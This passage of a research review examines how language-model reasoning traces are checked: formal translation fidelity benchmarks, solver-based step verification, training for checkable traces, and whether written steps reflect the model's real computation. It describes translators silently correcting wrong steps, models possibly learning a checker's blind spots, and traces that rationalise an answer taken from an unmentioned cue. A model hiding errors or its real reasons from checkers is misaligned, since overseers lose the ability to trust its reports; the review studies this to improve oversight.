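| Leaving the box closed guarantees a refund | $\neg O \to D$ | Invalid |
| Both | $O \leftrightarrow \neg D$ | Valid |

Many logic textbooks translate "unless" as $\neg O \to D$. This formula means that a refund is owed if the box is unopened, but it implies nothing about opened boxes. Suppose Dana opened the box and was owed a refund because the item was broken. Then $O$, $D$ and $G$ are all true, so every premise holds and the conclusion is false.

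A solver would evaluate all three formulas correctly, but its result applies to the trace only if each formula keeps the meaning of the original sentence, a property called translation fidelity.

The trace's next step is "Suppose Dana opened it. Then no refund was due", which follows only if opening the box cancels the refund. A translator that has read the whole trace will therefore probably choose $O \to \neg D$. That is sensible if the aim is to recover the reading the model used. But if the model copied the rule from the shop's terms, and the shop does refund opened items that turn out to be broken, that reading is wrong. A translator that picks whichever reading makes the step valid will hide the mistake.

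### Why invalid steps must stay invalid

*FaithformBench* measures how often translators hide mistakes in mathematics. (The paper calls translation fidelity "faithfulness", a word that other researchers use for whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer.) It treats a reasoning step as a piece of text that draws a conclusion from some assumptions. The translator has to turn the step into a sequent, which is a list of premises, the symbol $\vdash$ and a conclusion:

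$$\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n \vdash \psi$$

A sequent claims that the conclusion $\psi$ follows from the premises. For example, a step about three real numbers might conclude that $a$ is greater than $c$ because $a$ is greater than $b$ and $b$ is greater than $c$. Its sequent is

$$a, b, c : \mathbb{R},\quad a > b,\quad b > c \;\vdash\; a > c$$

A translation is faithful if it has the same logical meaning as the step. If the step wrongly concludes that $c > a$, the sequent must also conclude that $c > a$, which makes it false. Earlier tests mostly used correct statements, which can't show whether a translator preserves errors. A translator that turned every step into some true theorem would do well on correct statements, but a checker that relied on it would never find a mistake.

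Apart from producing no usable formula at all, a translator can fail in three ways:

| Failure | Original step | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Error induction | Valid | False |
| Silent correction | Invalid | True |
| Semantic drift | Valid or invalid | Has the right truth value but a different meaning |

The paper illustrates semantic drift with an imaginary translator that writes $0 = 0$ for every valid step and $0 = 1$ for every invalid one, so the translation keeps each step's validity but none of its meaning.

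### How the test works

The test needs no reference translations. It takes a correct step, makes a wrong version of it, and has the translator formalise both. A program then tries to prove each formula and its negation in Lean. If it disproves the formula for the correct step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the formula for the wrong step, the translator has silently corrected the error.

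The steps come from 1,179 solutions in ProcessBench that people had marked as error-free. GPT-5.2 turned each solution into a dependency graph, and each step consists of one claim with the claims it directly depends on. Removing 2,298 statements that only define something, such as "Let $x = 5$", left 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 then altered each step as little as possible to make it plausibly wrong, for example by changing a sign or a bound. On average, three language models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked, and people who checked a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement on 95.9% of them.

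Let $E$ be the share of correct steps whose formula the prover refuted, $S$ the share of altered steps whose formula it proved, and $F$ the share of all steps, correct and altered, for which the translator produced no usable formula. The overall score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E + \tfrac{1}{2}S + F$$

For example, if the rates were 4%, 20% and 6%, the score would be 18%. The score is a lower bound on the share of bad translations because it leaves out semantic drift and any formula that the prover could neither prove nor refute. The prover was a small model with two attempts per formula, so it probably missed some failures.

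### Which translators correct errors

*FaithformBench* tested four small models trained to write Lean and four general-purpose models:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Goedel | Best overall score of the trained four, with the fewest induced errors but the most silent correction |
| StepFun | Second of the trained four |
| Kimina and Herald | Well behind StepFun |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best overall scores of all, ahead of Goedel on every collection of problems |
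| GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus | Less silent correction than the trained models |

The paper concludes that training creates a tension, since the trained models that handle correct steps best are also the most likely to repair wrong ones. This is plausible, because their developers trained them to produce provable theorems. But part of the pattern comes from how the paper counts, because $S$ is a share of all altered steps, including those that the system failed to translate and so couldn't silently correct. Goedel had the fewest such failures, so it had the most opportunities to correct steps silently. A rate based only on successful translations would be a fairer comparison.

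The advantage of the general-purpose models is also hard to interpret. Their prompt included the instruction "Do NOT correct the user's mathematical statements" and examples of false statements translated as written. The paper describes this prompt only for those four models, so their advantage may come from the instructions rather than from general training. If so, anyone building a checker might benefit from using similar instructions.

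The examples in the paper show that silent correction takes several forms:

| Altered step | System | What the system did | Why Lean accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 54 = 118$ | StepFun | Wrote 108 | The equation is now right |
| The line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 | Wrote $12 = 12$ | The geometry is gone |
| If $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (it is 45) | Kimina | Made $x$ a natural number | No natural number satisfies the premise, so anything follows |
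| $\frac{1}{n^2+5n+4} = \frac{1}{(n+2)(n+3)}$ | Qwen Plus | Made $n$ a natural number | Division of natural numbers rounds down in Lean, so both sides are 0 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | Added the same equation as a premise | The conclusion repeats the premise |

Only StepFun corrected the error itself. The other systems kept the error and changed what surrounded it, so a program that compared the numbers in the step with those in the formula would miss these changes. LogicTrack's test for contradictory premises should catch Kimina's formula, at least if the solver can determine that no natural number satisfies the premises, but it wouldn't catch the others.

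The problem in the last example comes partly from the test. The correct version, "Change = amount paid − total cost", is a definition. It is false if the translator writes it as a claim about any three numbers. If the translator instead adds each version's own equation as a premise, the wrong version passes too. To get both versions right, the translator must bring in the correct definition of change from outside the step and add it as a premise.

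Herald translated a valid step into a false formula. The step claimed that the cubes of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, the roots of a particular equation, add up to 3. Herald kept the condition $abc = 1$ but omitted the equation. The prover refuted the formula with 1, −1 and −1, whose cubes add up to −1. A checker that relied on this formula would have wrongly rejected the model's step.

### The words a formula is written in

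Outside mathematics, a translator also has to choose which symbols to use. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, survey research on translating ordinary sentences into first-order logic. They point out that a formula has meaning only relative to a set of symbols, what each symbol stands for, and any background rules that connect them. For example, $Cube(x)$ could mean "$x$ is a cube" or "$x$ is a room", depending on what $Cube$ is chosen to stand for.

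Their example is "Every student passed some exam". One formula treats passing as a relation between students and exams, a second gives each student the single property of having passed some exam, and a third includes grades. All three can be correct, but the second can't be used to work out which exam anyone passed. If a later step in a trace depends on which exam a student passed, the solver will report that the step doesn't follow, even though each sentence seemed well translated on its own.

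This makes translators hard to compare, because two formulas may differ in their symbols, their logic, or both. Brunello and colleagues recommend giving every system the same symbols with the same meanings and then testing whether its formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. They criticise a popular softer score, which counts how often two formulas agree when "all" and "some" are ignored. This score can't distinguish "Everyone trusts someone" from "There is someone whom everyone trusts".

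Many researchers avoid reference formulas and check only whether the solver reaches the right verdict on the whole argument. But a wrong formula can give the right verdict. Suppose the shop's rule is $O \to \neg D$, and a translator writes $O \leftrightarrow \neg D$. The argument is valid either way, so the translation passes the test. The wrong formula also implies that every closed box gets a refund, so an unsupported later step about Sam's closed box could pass.

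Even the reference formulas contain mistakes. Experts wrote the formulas in FOLIO, a widely used dataset, and a theorem prover confirmed that these preserved the intended verdicts. Brunello and colleagues still report a high rate of ambiguous or incorrect formulas in FOLIO's validation set and in part of another dataset, MALLS. These errors can substantially distort a model's measured performance.

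According to the survey, leading reasoning models translate well with a simple chain-of-thought prompt when they are given the symbols. Choosing the symbols has received little attention, and nobody has a reliable way to check that a formula captures a sentence's meaning. The survey also calls for benchmarks that include ambiguity. Existing ones tend to overlook it, so strong results on them don't show how a model would handle an ambiguous word such as "unless".

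### The same formula in a different logic

A translator can also choose the right symbols and formula but the wrong logic. "If something must be so, then it is so" is written $\Box p \to p$, where $\Box$ means "must", whether "must" expresses necessity or duty. The principle holds for necessity but not for duty, since people don't always do their duty, so Dana's argument needs the premise that the clerk follows the rule.

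Logicians call a statement necessary if it is true in every possible situation that can be reached from the present one. Different rules about what can be reached give different logics. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, tested whether language models account for such differences.

Andrieu and Sileo built 160 pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair have the same premises and conclusion but different rules for moving between situations, and theorem provers confirmed that the correct answers are opposite. In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding. The conclusion is that from every reachable situation, one can reach a situation where both are true. This follows if every route can be travelled in both directions, because one can always return to the start, but not if the rule allows one-way routes.

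A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both problems correctly. Guessing would score 25%, giving the same answer to both problems would score 0%, and reading the rule but not the formula would score at most 50%.

| Model | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |
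| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning before it answers | 88.1% |

Claude's score is low mainly because more than a quarter of its pairs had no readable answer. It got 89.7% of the others right. The other low scores come from models that answered immediately. Letting DeepSeek V4 Flash reason first removed most of its errors, so a translator should reason before it writes a formula.

The experiment tested judgements of validity rather than translation, so it supports this advice only indirectly. When Andrieu and Sileo left out the rules about situations, and so didn't state which logic applied, different models' answers fitted different familiar logics best. A trace seldom specifies which kind of "must" it uses, so two translators might likewise treat the same sentence differently without either reporting a choice.

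### Translating back and asking the user

Defenders of translation usually argue that nobody has to trust a single formula. A system can translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original, produce several translations, and show people the premises. Each of these checks catches some errors.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, combine back-translation with tests and a question to the user. Their system, Monty, translates English statements about what a piece of Java code does. For example, one statement is that when a program inserts an item at a valid position in a list, the item ends up at that position. Monty works as follows:

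1. A language model writes five candidate formulas.
2. A program runs the code on many generated inputs and records which candidates are always true and which ones fail.
3. A language model translates each candidate back into English. It then compares the two English versions clause by clause and gives a score from −1 to 1. Monty repeats the scoring eight times and drops candidates that average below 0.6.
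4. Monty keeps the best candidate that passed the tests and the best one that failed. If it has both, it looks for a case where they disagree and asks the user about it.

Keeping failed candidate formulas is important because either the statement or the code may be wrong. Many earlier systems assumed that the statement was true and discarded any formula that the code violated, which is another form of silent correction.

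A checker of reasoning traces could ask the same sort of question. The formulas $O \to \neg D$ and $\neg O \to D$ have different truth values when Dana opened the box and a refund was due anyway. The checker could ask the shop, "Can a customer who has opened the box still be owed a refund?" Anyone who knows the rule can answer without knowing logic. The checker would need to ask only when one reading makes a step valid and another doesn't.

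Monty's developers compared a formula with a reference by having a program generate inputs and look for one on which the two differ. Finding one proves that they aren't equivalent, but the program can miss a difference that exists. For instance, $x > 0$ and $x \ge 0$ differ only at $x = 0$. The published accuracy could therefore be slightly too high. For Dana's rule, the program could determine with certainty whether the two are equivalent by trying all four combinations of $O$ and $D$.

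The table compares the model's first translation with what Monty returned. Monty sometimes returns nothing, so the last column covers fewer statements:

| Statements | Model | First translation correct | Monty's answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (416) | GPT-oss | 85.3% | 92.8% |
| Main set (416) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 91.6% |
| Written by a person (39) | GPT-oss | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Written by a person (39) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.1% | 85.2% |
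| Deliberately wrong (66) | GPT-oss | 54.5% | 61.3% |
| Deliberately wrong (66) | Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.7% | 22.7% |

Results are much worse for deliberately wrong statements. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models tend to write assertions that look valid. This agrees with *FaithformBench* and extends its finding from mathematics to software, though some of the wrong statements may simply have been confusing.

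The back-translation score is a weak signal by itself. When one correct and one incorrect candidate are picked at random, the correct one scores higher only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The evidence about ambiguity is also thin. For each model, asking the user a question could have led to the right formula in only nine of the 416 main cases, and the "user" was a program that had the reference formula. A language model also wrote the main set's English sentences from the formulas, and such sentences are probably less ambiguous than those people write.

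Back-translation can also miss the problem in Dana's argument. A correct English version of $\neg O \to D$ is "A refund was due unless Dana opened the box". This matches the original almost word for word, and so would an English version of $O \to \neg D$ that used "unless". Monty's prompt calls for a more literal version, such as "If Dana did not open the box, a refund was due". A judge could still reasonably accept this version, because the original sentence can mean that.

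### Several translations and a filter

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) answers each logic question by translating it many times. A language model drafts 20 plans in English, each listing the people or things involved and how to translate each condition. The model then turns each plan into a program for a solver. The system discards any program that fails to run, allows no answer, or allows more than one, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

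Most of the improvement comes from the filter. On puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4 answered 41.8% correctly with one plan and no filter. Using twenty plans raised this to 45.1%, and adding the filter raised it to 78.4%. On three easier collections, where accuracy was already above 98%, the filter made no real difference. Stronger models also have less to gain. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% with ordinary chain of thought and 95.4% with the full method.

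But the filter relies on each exam question having exactly one right answer, so a translation that allows none or several must be wrong. A step checker has no such guarantee for the steps in a trace.

Suppose a checker applied the filter to Dana's argument anyway. The question is whether she opened the box, and the system accepts an answer only if the premises entail it. With $\neg O \to D$, they entail neither answer, so the filter discards that translation. With $O \to \neg D$, they entail that she didn't open it, so the filter keeps that translation. This would be good evidence for the second reading in an exam, but a checker that relies on it assumes that the argument works, which is what it is supposed to find out.

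Several translations can still help a checker if it treats disagreement between them as a warning instead of settling it by vote. But as with asking a judge several times, this can't catch a mistake that every translation shares. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that systematic translation errors may survive their method. The final answer was still wrong for about 15% of the questions where at least one GPT-4 translation passed the filter. Using models from different developers should help, since Brunello and colleagues report that different model families make different mistakes.

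### Premises that people can read

Showing the premises in plain English is probably the best safeguard against misread rules. Someone who works in the shop can tell at once whether "If Dana opened the box, no refund was due" is right. This also works for premises the checker has added, including those VeriCoT generates to make a step pass.

People can miss translation errors because they read the English, while the solver checks only the formula. VeriCoT's formula $qualifies(c)$ dropped the year, but a reader who sees "Charlie qualifies in 2023" next to it might not notice. Similarly, "for every natural number $n$" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how Lean divides natural numbers. Reading an English version made from the formula alone would be safer than reading the original sentence, because anything missing from the formula should also be missing from the English. But a language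 model has to write that version, and it can add plausible details that aren't in the formula.

Reading the premises also takes time, and longer traces have more of them. It makes sense to show people only the premises that the answer depends on, starting with those the translations disagree on.

### What to measure outside mathematics

None of these studies establishes how often a translator hides errors in legal, medical or everyday reasoning. *FaithformBench*'s method doesn't transfer directly. Changing a number usually makes a mathematical step invalid, but whether a step in tax law is valid often depends on which unstated premises the reader allows. Experts would have to agree on those premises before anyone altered the step.

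A good test would use steps from real traces, including some with mistakes the model made itself, and plenty of sentences with "unless", "may", "usually" and "suppose". Every translator would get the same symbols with the same meanings. Experts would describe several situations for each sentence and decide whether the sentence is true in each. For the shop's rule, one situation would be a customer who opened the box and was still owed a refund. A program would evaluate the translator's formula in the same situations and compare the results with the experts' answers. This would detect semantic drift, which the proof-based test misses, and the experts wouldn't have to write any logic. If the experts disagreed about a situation, the sentence would count as ambiguous, and the translator would get credit for reporting the ambiguity.

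An evaluation should report the share of invalid steps that pass and the share of valid steps that fail, both for all steps and for only those the system translated. The same language model should also judge the steps directly in English, with the same premises and the same amount of computation. If translating the steps and checking them with a solver lets through as many invalid steps as judging them in English, there would be little reason to translate that kind of reasoning.

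## What a checkable form costs the reasoner

Splitting a finished trace can't change its answer, because the model has already written it. The splitter may misread the trace, but splitting uses only the checker's time. The answer can change when the checker sends its verdict back to the model, when a prompt makes the model write in small steps with named premises, or when developers train the model on traces that pass.

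Requiring a checkable form could hurt reasoning because models write traces partly to find the answer. Plans, guesses and doubts take up roughly a sixth to a third of a long mathematical trace, and a form that allows only claims and premises would exclude them. The form could also help by making the model work out what each step depends on. Earlier tests of partly formal styles, such as CoMAT, had mixed results.

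### Steps as nodes and edges

Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*, had models write every step in three parts. One of their problems asks for how many whole numbers $k$ from −300 to 300 the equation $2\log(x-1) = \log k$ has exactly one real solution. (The answer is 300, because every positive $k$ gives one.) Step 4 of a solution looks like this:

| Part | What it contains | Step 4 |
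|---|---|---|
| Edge | The justification | The equation in step 1 contains $\log(x-1)$, and a logarithm needs a positive number |
| Parents | The earlier steps it uses | Step 1 |
| Node | The conclusion | $x$ must be greater than 1 |

The model writes the justification first, so it can reason before it commits to a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues reversed this order for a reference collection of 2,894 solutions, fixing all the conclusions first and adding the parents and justifications afterwards. This made the conclusions easier to verify.

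They acknowledge that a step can be divided into edge and node in more than one way, since the same reasoning can be worded differently and a model may leave its justification unstated. In their theory, the graph for a whole problem can still be unique if each step has a single conclusion. In practice, how much goes into a step depends on the model. On problems from AIME 2025, the school mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 wrote about 18 steps per solution and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 33.

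### A used step can still be false

Zhang and colleagues call a trace logically closed if a later step uses every step except the final answer. A trace that is closed and has the right answer counts as "perfect reasoning". The perfect reasoning rate is the average, over many sampled traces, of

$$\delta_{close} \times \delta_{final}$$

where $\delta_{close}$ is 1 if the trace is closed, $\delta_{final}$ is 1 if the answer is right, and each is otherwise 0. On AIME 2025, with 32 traces per problem, the results were:

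| Model | Right answer | Right answer and closed | Average steps when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4% | 17.0% | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1% | 15.8% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.4% | 15.9% | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.5% | 20.9% | 17.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5% | 16.8% | 15.9 |

The models differ much more in the first column than in the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that searching through possibilities raises a model's accuracy but barely changes its ability to reason perfectly.

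The measure can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't check whether a step is true or follows from its parents. The trace that put Charlie's age at "at most 15" would count as perfect reasoning, since it uses the false claim and reaches the right answer. Dana's valid argument would fail because it mentions the date of purchase and never uses it. A model that solves a problem a second way to check its result will also fail unless the final answer cites the check. One of the paper's examples of a failure is a geometry solution that mixes two methods and gets the right answer.

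Length matters as well. Of the right answers, 63% were closed for GPT-4.1 and only 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini's solutions were nearly twice as long. If each step had the same independent chance of going unused, these figures would imply a chance of about 3% for GPT-4.1 and 4% for Gemini. That is a small difference in how the two models reason. (Qwen3-30B, at about 5%, does seem to leave more steps unused.)

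In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that a Lean proof is also a graph of this kind. But Lean checks every inference in the graph, and it accepts a proof that contains an unused step. The gap in the table is therefore between right answers and tidy derivations. Tidiness still helps a checker by giving it less to read and fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

### Did the format lower accuracy?

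Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 solve the AIME problems in ordinary prose. It got 25.7% right, compared with 26.5% in the DAG-Math format, and they conclude that the format doesn't degrade the model's reasoning. The difference is about eight traces out of 960. The format also had an advantage, because its prompt included four worked examples and the prose prompt had none.

Those examples affect accuracy more than the choice between the two styles does. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the example solutions instead of o4-mini, GPT-4.1's accuracy in the format fell to 22.7%. Presenting the instructions as a table lowered it to 24.3%. So the experiment rules out a very large drop in accuracy from the format for this model on these problems, but not a drop of a few points.

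More of the formatted traces were closed, partly because the prompt requires the model to leave out irrelevant steps and to cite every step but the last in a later one. A model that writes from left to right often can't know whether it will need a step, so it must either plan the solution in advance or add a citation later to satisfy the rule. The result also depends on which model identifies the dependencies in the graph. For ordinary prose, the perfect reasoning rate was 10.4% with GPT-4.1, 7.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 4.7% with o4-mini.

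Letting a model reason freely before it writes the formatted solution seems to help. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with its thinking mode on, its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.0%, and the share of its right answers that were closed rose from 32% to 56%. Thinking uses more computation, so the gains can't be attributed to the format alone, but the result suggests that a model can explore in one form and present its solution in another.

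### More verified steps, fewer right answers

LogicTrack sends each step to a solver and makes the model retry steps that fail. Hu and colleagues tested it on seven models, and it raised each model's average accuracy over all the questions by between 0.2 and 7.8 points. But across 56 combinations of model and question set, accuracy rose in 29, fell in 18 and stayed the same in nine. The share of verified steps went up in 17 of the 18 combinations where accuracy fell.

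The contrast between datasets is clearest for GPT-4o-mini. On LogiQA, a set of logical reading-comprehension questions, its share of unverified steps fell from 46.3% to 16.1%, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.5%. On ProofWriter's artificial puzzles, its share of unverified steps fell from 37.5% to 23.8%, and its accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9%.

It's tempting to explain this by the kind of reasoning. ProofWriter's facts and rules translate easily into logic, whereas LogiQA's passages use ordinary language, so a solver might push the model away from good informal arguments. Hu and colleagues don't test this explanation, and their other models don't fit it:

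| Model | LogiQA, ordinary | LogiQA, LogicTrack | ProofWriter, ordinary | ProofWriter, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 62.5% | 65.9% | 88.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50.9% | 55.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 57.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.3% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7% | 51.7% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
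| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.1% | 62.5% | 80.4% | 78.4% |

On LogiQA, only GPT-4o-mini got worse. On ProofWriter, where the explanation predicts gains, four of the seven models got slightly worse. The published percentages fit a LogiQA test of 176 questions, so GPT-4o-mini's loss there is 13 questions, which could be chance. Its gain on ProofWriter, 51 of 199 questions, is too large to be chance.

Accuracy can also rise while verification gets worse. In an experiment on the tax questions, Hu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B retry a step only when its premises were unacceptable, whether or not the solver could prove it. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 64.0%, but so did the share of unverified steps, from 39.1% to 48.8%. When the model also retried steps the solver couldn't prove, unverified steps fell to 9.9% and accuracy was 63.6%. For this model, all of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from better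 premises or from trying again. For GPT-4o-mini, also retrying unproved steps added about two points to accuracy.

None of this measures the cost of the format itself, because the "ordinary" traces use the same three-part steps as LogicTrack's. There is no comparison with free prose, or with a model that gets as many retries but isn't told what went wrong.

### Revising and training for steps that pass

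When a model revised its traces in response to VeriCoT's error reports, more traces passed its check, but accuracy changed little. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, accuracy went from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter, from 81.4% to 82.0% on the biomedical questions and from 80.0% to 81.4% on the tax questions. On ProofWriter, a pass also became a less reliable sign of a correct answer, as the share of passing traces with the right answer fell from 94.1% to 90.1%.

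Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version learned from randomly chosen traces and another from traces that had passed VeriCoT. A third received further training on pairs of traces for the same question, one that passed and one that failed, and learned to prefer the first:

| Training | BioASQ, right answers | BioASQ, pass rate | ProofWriter, right answers | ProofWriter, pass rate |
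|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 22.8% | 47.5% | 21.8% |
| Random traces | 78.5% | 22.9% | 47.3% | 24.6% |
| Verified traces | 79.7% | 22.9% | 51.1% | 23.2% |
| Verified traces, then pairs | 79.4% | 26.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% |

Training on verified traces improved the model's answers but did not make its reasoning easier to verify. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher share of right answers among verified traces, which would help whatever form the steps took. They could test this by training another version of the model on unverified traces with the same share of right answers. Training on pairs, however, raised the pass rate by about four points with almost no change in accuracy. This is some evidence that a model can learn a more checkable style without becoming much less accurate. It may also learn the checker's limitations, such as VeriCoT's failure to translate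 "might".

LogicTrack's developers fine-tuned three models on about 6,000 traces. Some traces included a failed step, a marker for backtracking, and then a corrected version that had passed. The goal was for the models to catch their own errors without a solver. In the table, the overall figures for unverified steps after training come from averaging the published results by number of questions:

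| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Unverified steps, before and after | Accuracy on tax questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1%, 68.1% | 41.7%, 44.5% | 52.9%, 63.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.6%, 63.1% | 37.9%, 47.0% | 59.9%, 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3%, 71.2% | 47.4%, 46.7% | 62.5%, 63.6% |

Here too, accuracy rose but verifiability on the whole didn't. Qwen's starting figure is too high because the untrained model gave bare answers on one question set, and Hu and colleagues counted those as wholly unverified. They report that training improved step quality, but their measure counts verified steps only when the answer is right, so it can rise just because more answers are right.

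The tax questions are the best test of what carries over from training, because the training data contained none. On these questions, Llama improved by ten points, Mistral lost eight, and Qwen hardly changed. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from practice on similar questions.

The failed steps were useful, though. A version of Qwen trained without them had more unverified steps on every question set. This fits the earlier finding that deleting mistakes from training traces lowers a model's scores, and it's a reason not to train models only on arguments without failed steps.

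### Decomposition as a way of solving

Breaking a problem up can also help a model solve it. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses one prompt to propose a statement, a second to verify it, and a third to decide when there is enough to answer. Verified statements go into a graph, and later proposals can use any of them. The experiments used the same language model for all three prompts.

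The paper illustrates the benefit with the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 6, 11, 12 and 13, a model asked for the whole solution failed in all 1,000 attempts. When the task was only to choose a first operation, it chose correctly 64.8% of the time. Given the three numbers that remained, it finished correctly 8.0% of the time. Doing both in turn would succeed in

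$$0.648 \times 0.080 \approx 5.2\%$$

of attempts, even with no checking in between. A verifier that rejects bad first moves would improve on this. The full method solved 98% of its Game of 24 puzzles, 24 points more than the best earlier method.

GPT-4 answered 87.5% of 534 logic questions correctly with the method, a small advantage over the 85.0% for a majority vote over 16 ordinary traces. The paper's theoretical argument for the method assumes that the verifier is nearly perfect and that extra verified statements never make the next step harder. The second assumption is doubtful, since irrelevant text distracts language models even when it is true. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones already do much of this exploring and checking in their own traces.

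*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Teng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "atom" for a self-contained question, whereas an atomic claim is a statement. The method splits a question into smaller ones, answers those that don't depend on the others, and rewrites the rest as a simpler question with the same answer. It can repeat these steps several times. Suppose the question is how much change Sam gets from $20 after buying four pens at $3 each. The method would first work out the cost of the pens, then ask, "Sam pays $20 for pens that cost $12. How much change does he get?"

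The new question is easier because the model no longer has to read the earlier working. But if the model had wrongly calculated the cost as $14, the new question would include that figure as a given, and a checker that saw only the new question couldn't find the mistake. A form that helps the solver may therefore make checking harder, unless someone keeps the discarded steps.

With GPT-4o-mini, Atom of Thoughts beat ordinary chain of thought on all six test sets. The largest gain, from 67.2 to 80.6, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On mathematics, splitting accounts for little of the benefit:

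| Method | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Atom of Thoughts without splitting | 82.9% | 94.8% |
| Atom of Thoughts without the dependency graph | 82.7% | 94.3% |
| Full method | 83.6% | 95.0% |

The model keeps most of the gain when it rewrites the question without splitting it first. Teng and colleagues didn't run this comparison on HotpotQA, where splitting may matter more. They report that accuracy on MATH rose from 83.2% after one round to 92.7% after five, but only 207 of the 1,000 problems reached the fifth round, so the two figures describe different sets of problems. They admit that poor splits are frequent in practice and that the method can't detect or repair them.

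### Comparing free and constrained reasoning fairly

These studies mostly use small or older models on questions with short, known answers. To find out what a checkable form costs, the same current model should work on open-ended arguments under several conditions:

- It reasons in free prose.
- It writes every step with its premises from the start.
- It reasons freely, then rewrites its argument in the checkable form.
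- It writes in the checkable form, and a checker makes it retry steps that fail.
- It writes in the checkable form and retries equally often, but nobody tells it what was wrong.

Each condition should have the same number of worked examples and the same total budget, including whatever the checker uses. The questions should require suppositions, exceptions and degrees of doubt, such as whether a shop owes a refund in a case its rules don't cover. Experts should judge the conclusions and the arguments separately, all in the same layout so that they can't tell which condition produced them. They should judge every argument, including those the checker rejected, because a method can look accurate if it leaves the hard questions unanswered.

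If the model did worse when it wrote in the checkable form from the start, but not when it rewrote a free-form argument into that form, developers could avoid the drop in performance by letting it reason freely first and rewrite afterwards. The checker would then read an account of the reasoning that the model wrote after reaching its answer.

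## Whether the written steps are the steps the model took

A model may reach its answer first and then write a good argument that has nothing to do with how it got there. Whether this matters depends on what the reader wants from the trace. A reader who wants to know whether the conclusion holds needs only the text. If the premises about Dana are true and every step follows, she didn't open the box, whatever led the model to write the argument.

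Developers may need to know how a model reached its answer so they can fix a recurring mistake, predict how the model will answer the next question, or find out whether it relied on something it shouldn't have. A sound argument is not enough for these purposes. The trace must be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

A trace can be faithful but wrong, as when a model really does miscalculate Charlie's age, and a valid argument can be unfaithful. Suppose the question about Dana comes with a note that the shop's manager thinks she left the box closed, and the model takes its answer from the note and then writes a valid argument for it. If the note had said that she opened the box, the model might have chosen the other reading of "unless", under which the refund proves nothing. The manager's opinion would have determined how the model read the rule, but neither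 trace would mention the manager.

The best argument for looking inside the model is that a faithful trace and a rationalisation can be identical word for word. A checker that reads only the text must then give both the same verdict, however finely it splits them. Telling them apart requires changing the question or the trace and seeing what happens, or examining the model's computation directly.

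### Tracing a step through the network

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* examines the computation of Llama 3.1 8B. Its method, CRV, has four stages:

1. Each layer of the model has one part that moves information between tokens and another that processes each token separately. The researchers replace the second part with a transcoder, a substitute trained to produce nearly the same output. It represents the computation with at most 128 active features out of 131,072. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as multiplication.
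2. At the last token of a written step, a program works backwards from the model's output to the features and input tokens that influenced it. The result is an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly one component influenced another.
3. The program keeps the most influential components and calculates statistics about them, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected.
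4. A classifier uses these statistics to predict whether the step is correct.

Arrows in an attribution graph, unlike those in a dependency graph, show only that activity in one part of the network affected activity in another.

The researchers tested CRV on artificial true-or-false expressions, artificial arithmetic and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The scores below give the chance, in percent, that the method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50:

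| Method | True-or-false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV, trained on the same task | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| CRV, trained on all three tasks | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| CRV, trained on one other task (better of two) | 61.6 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
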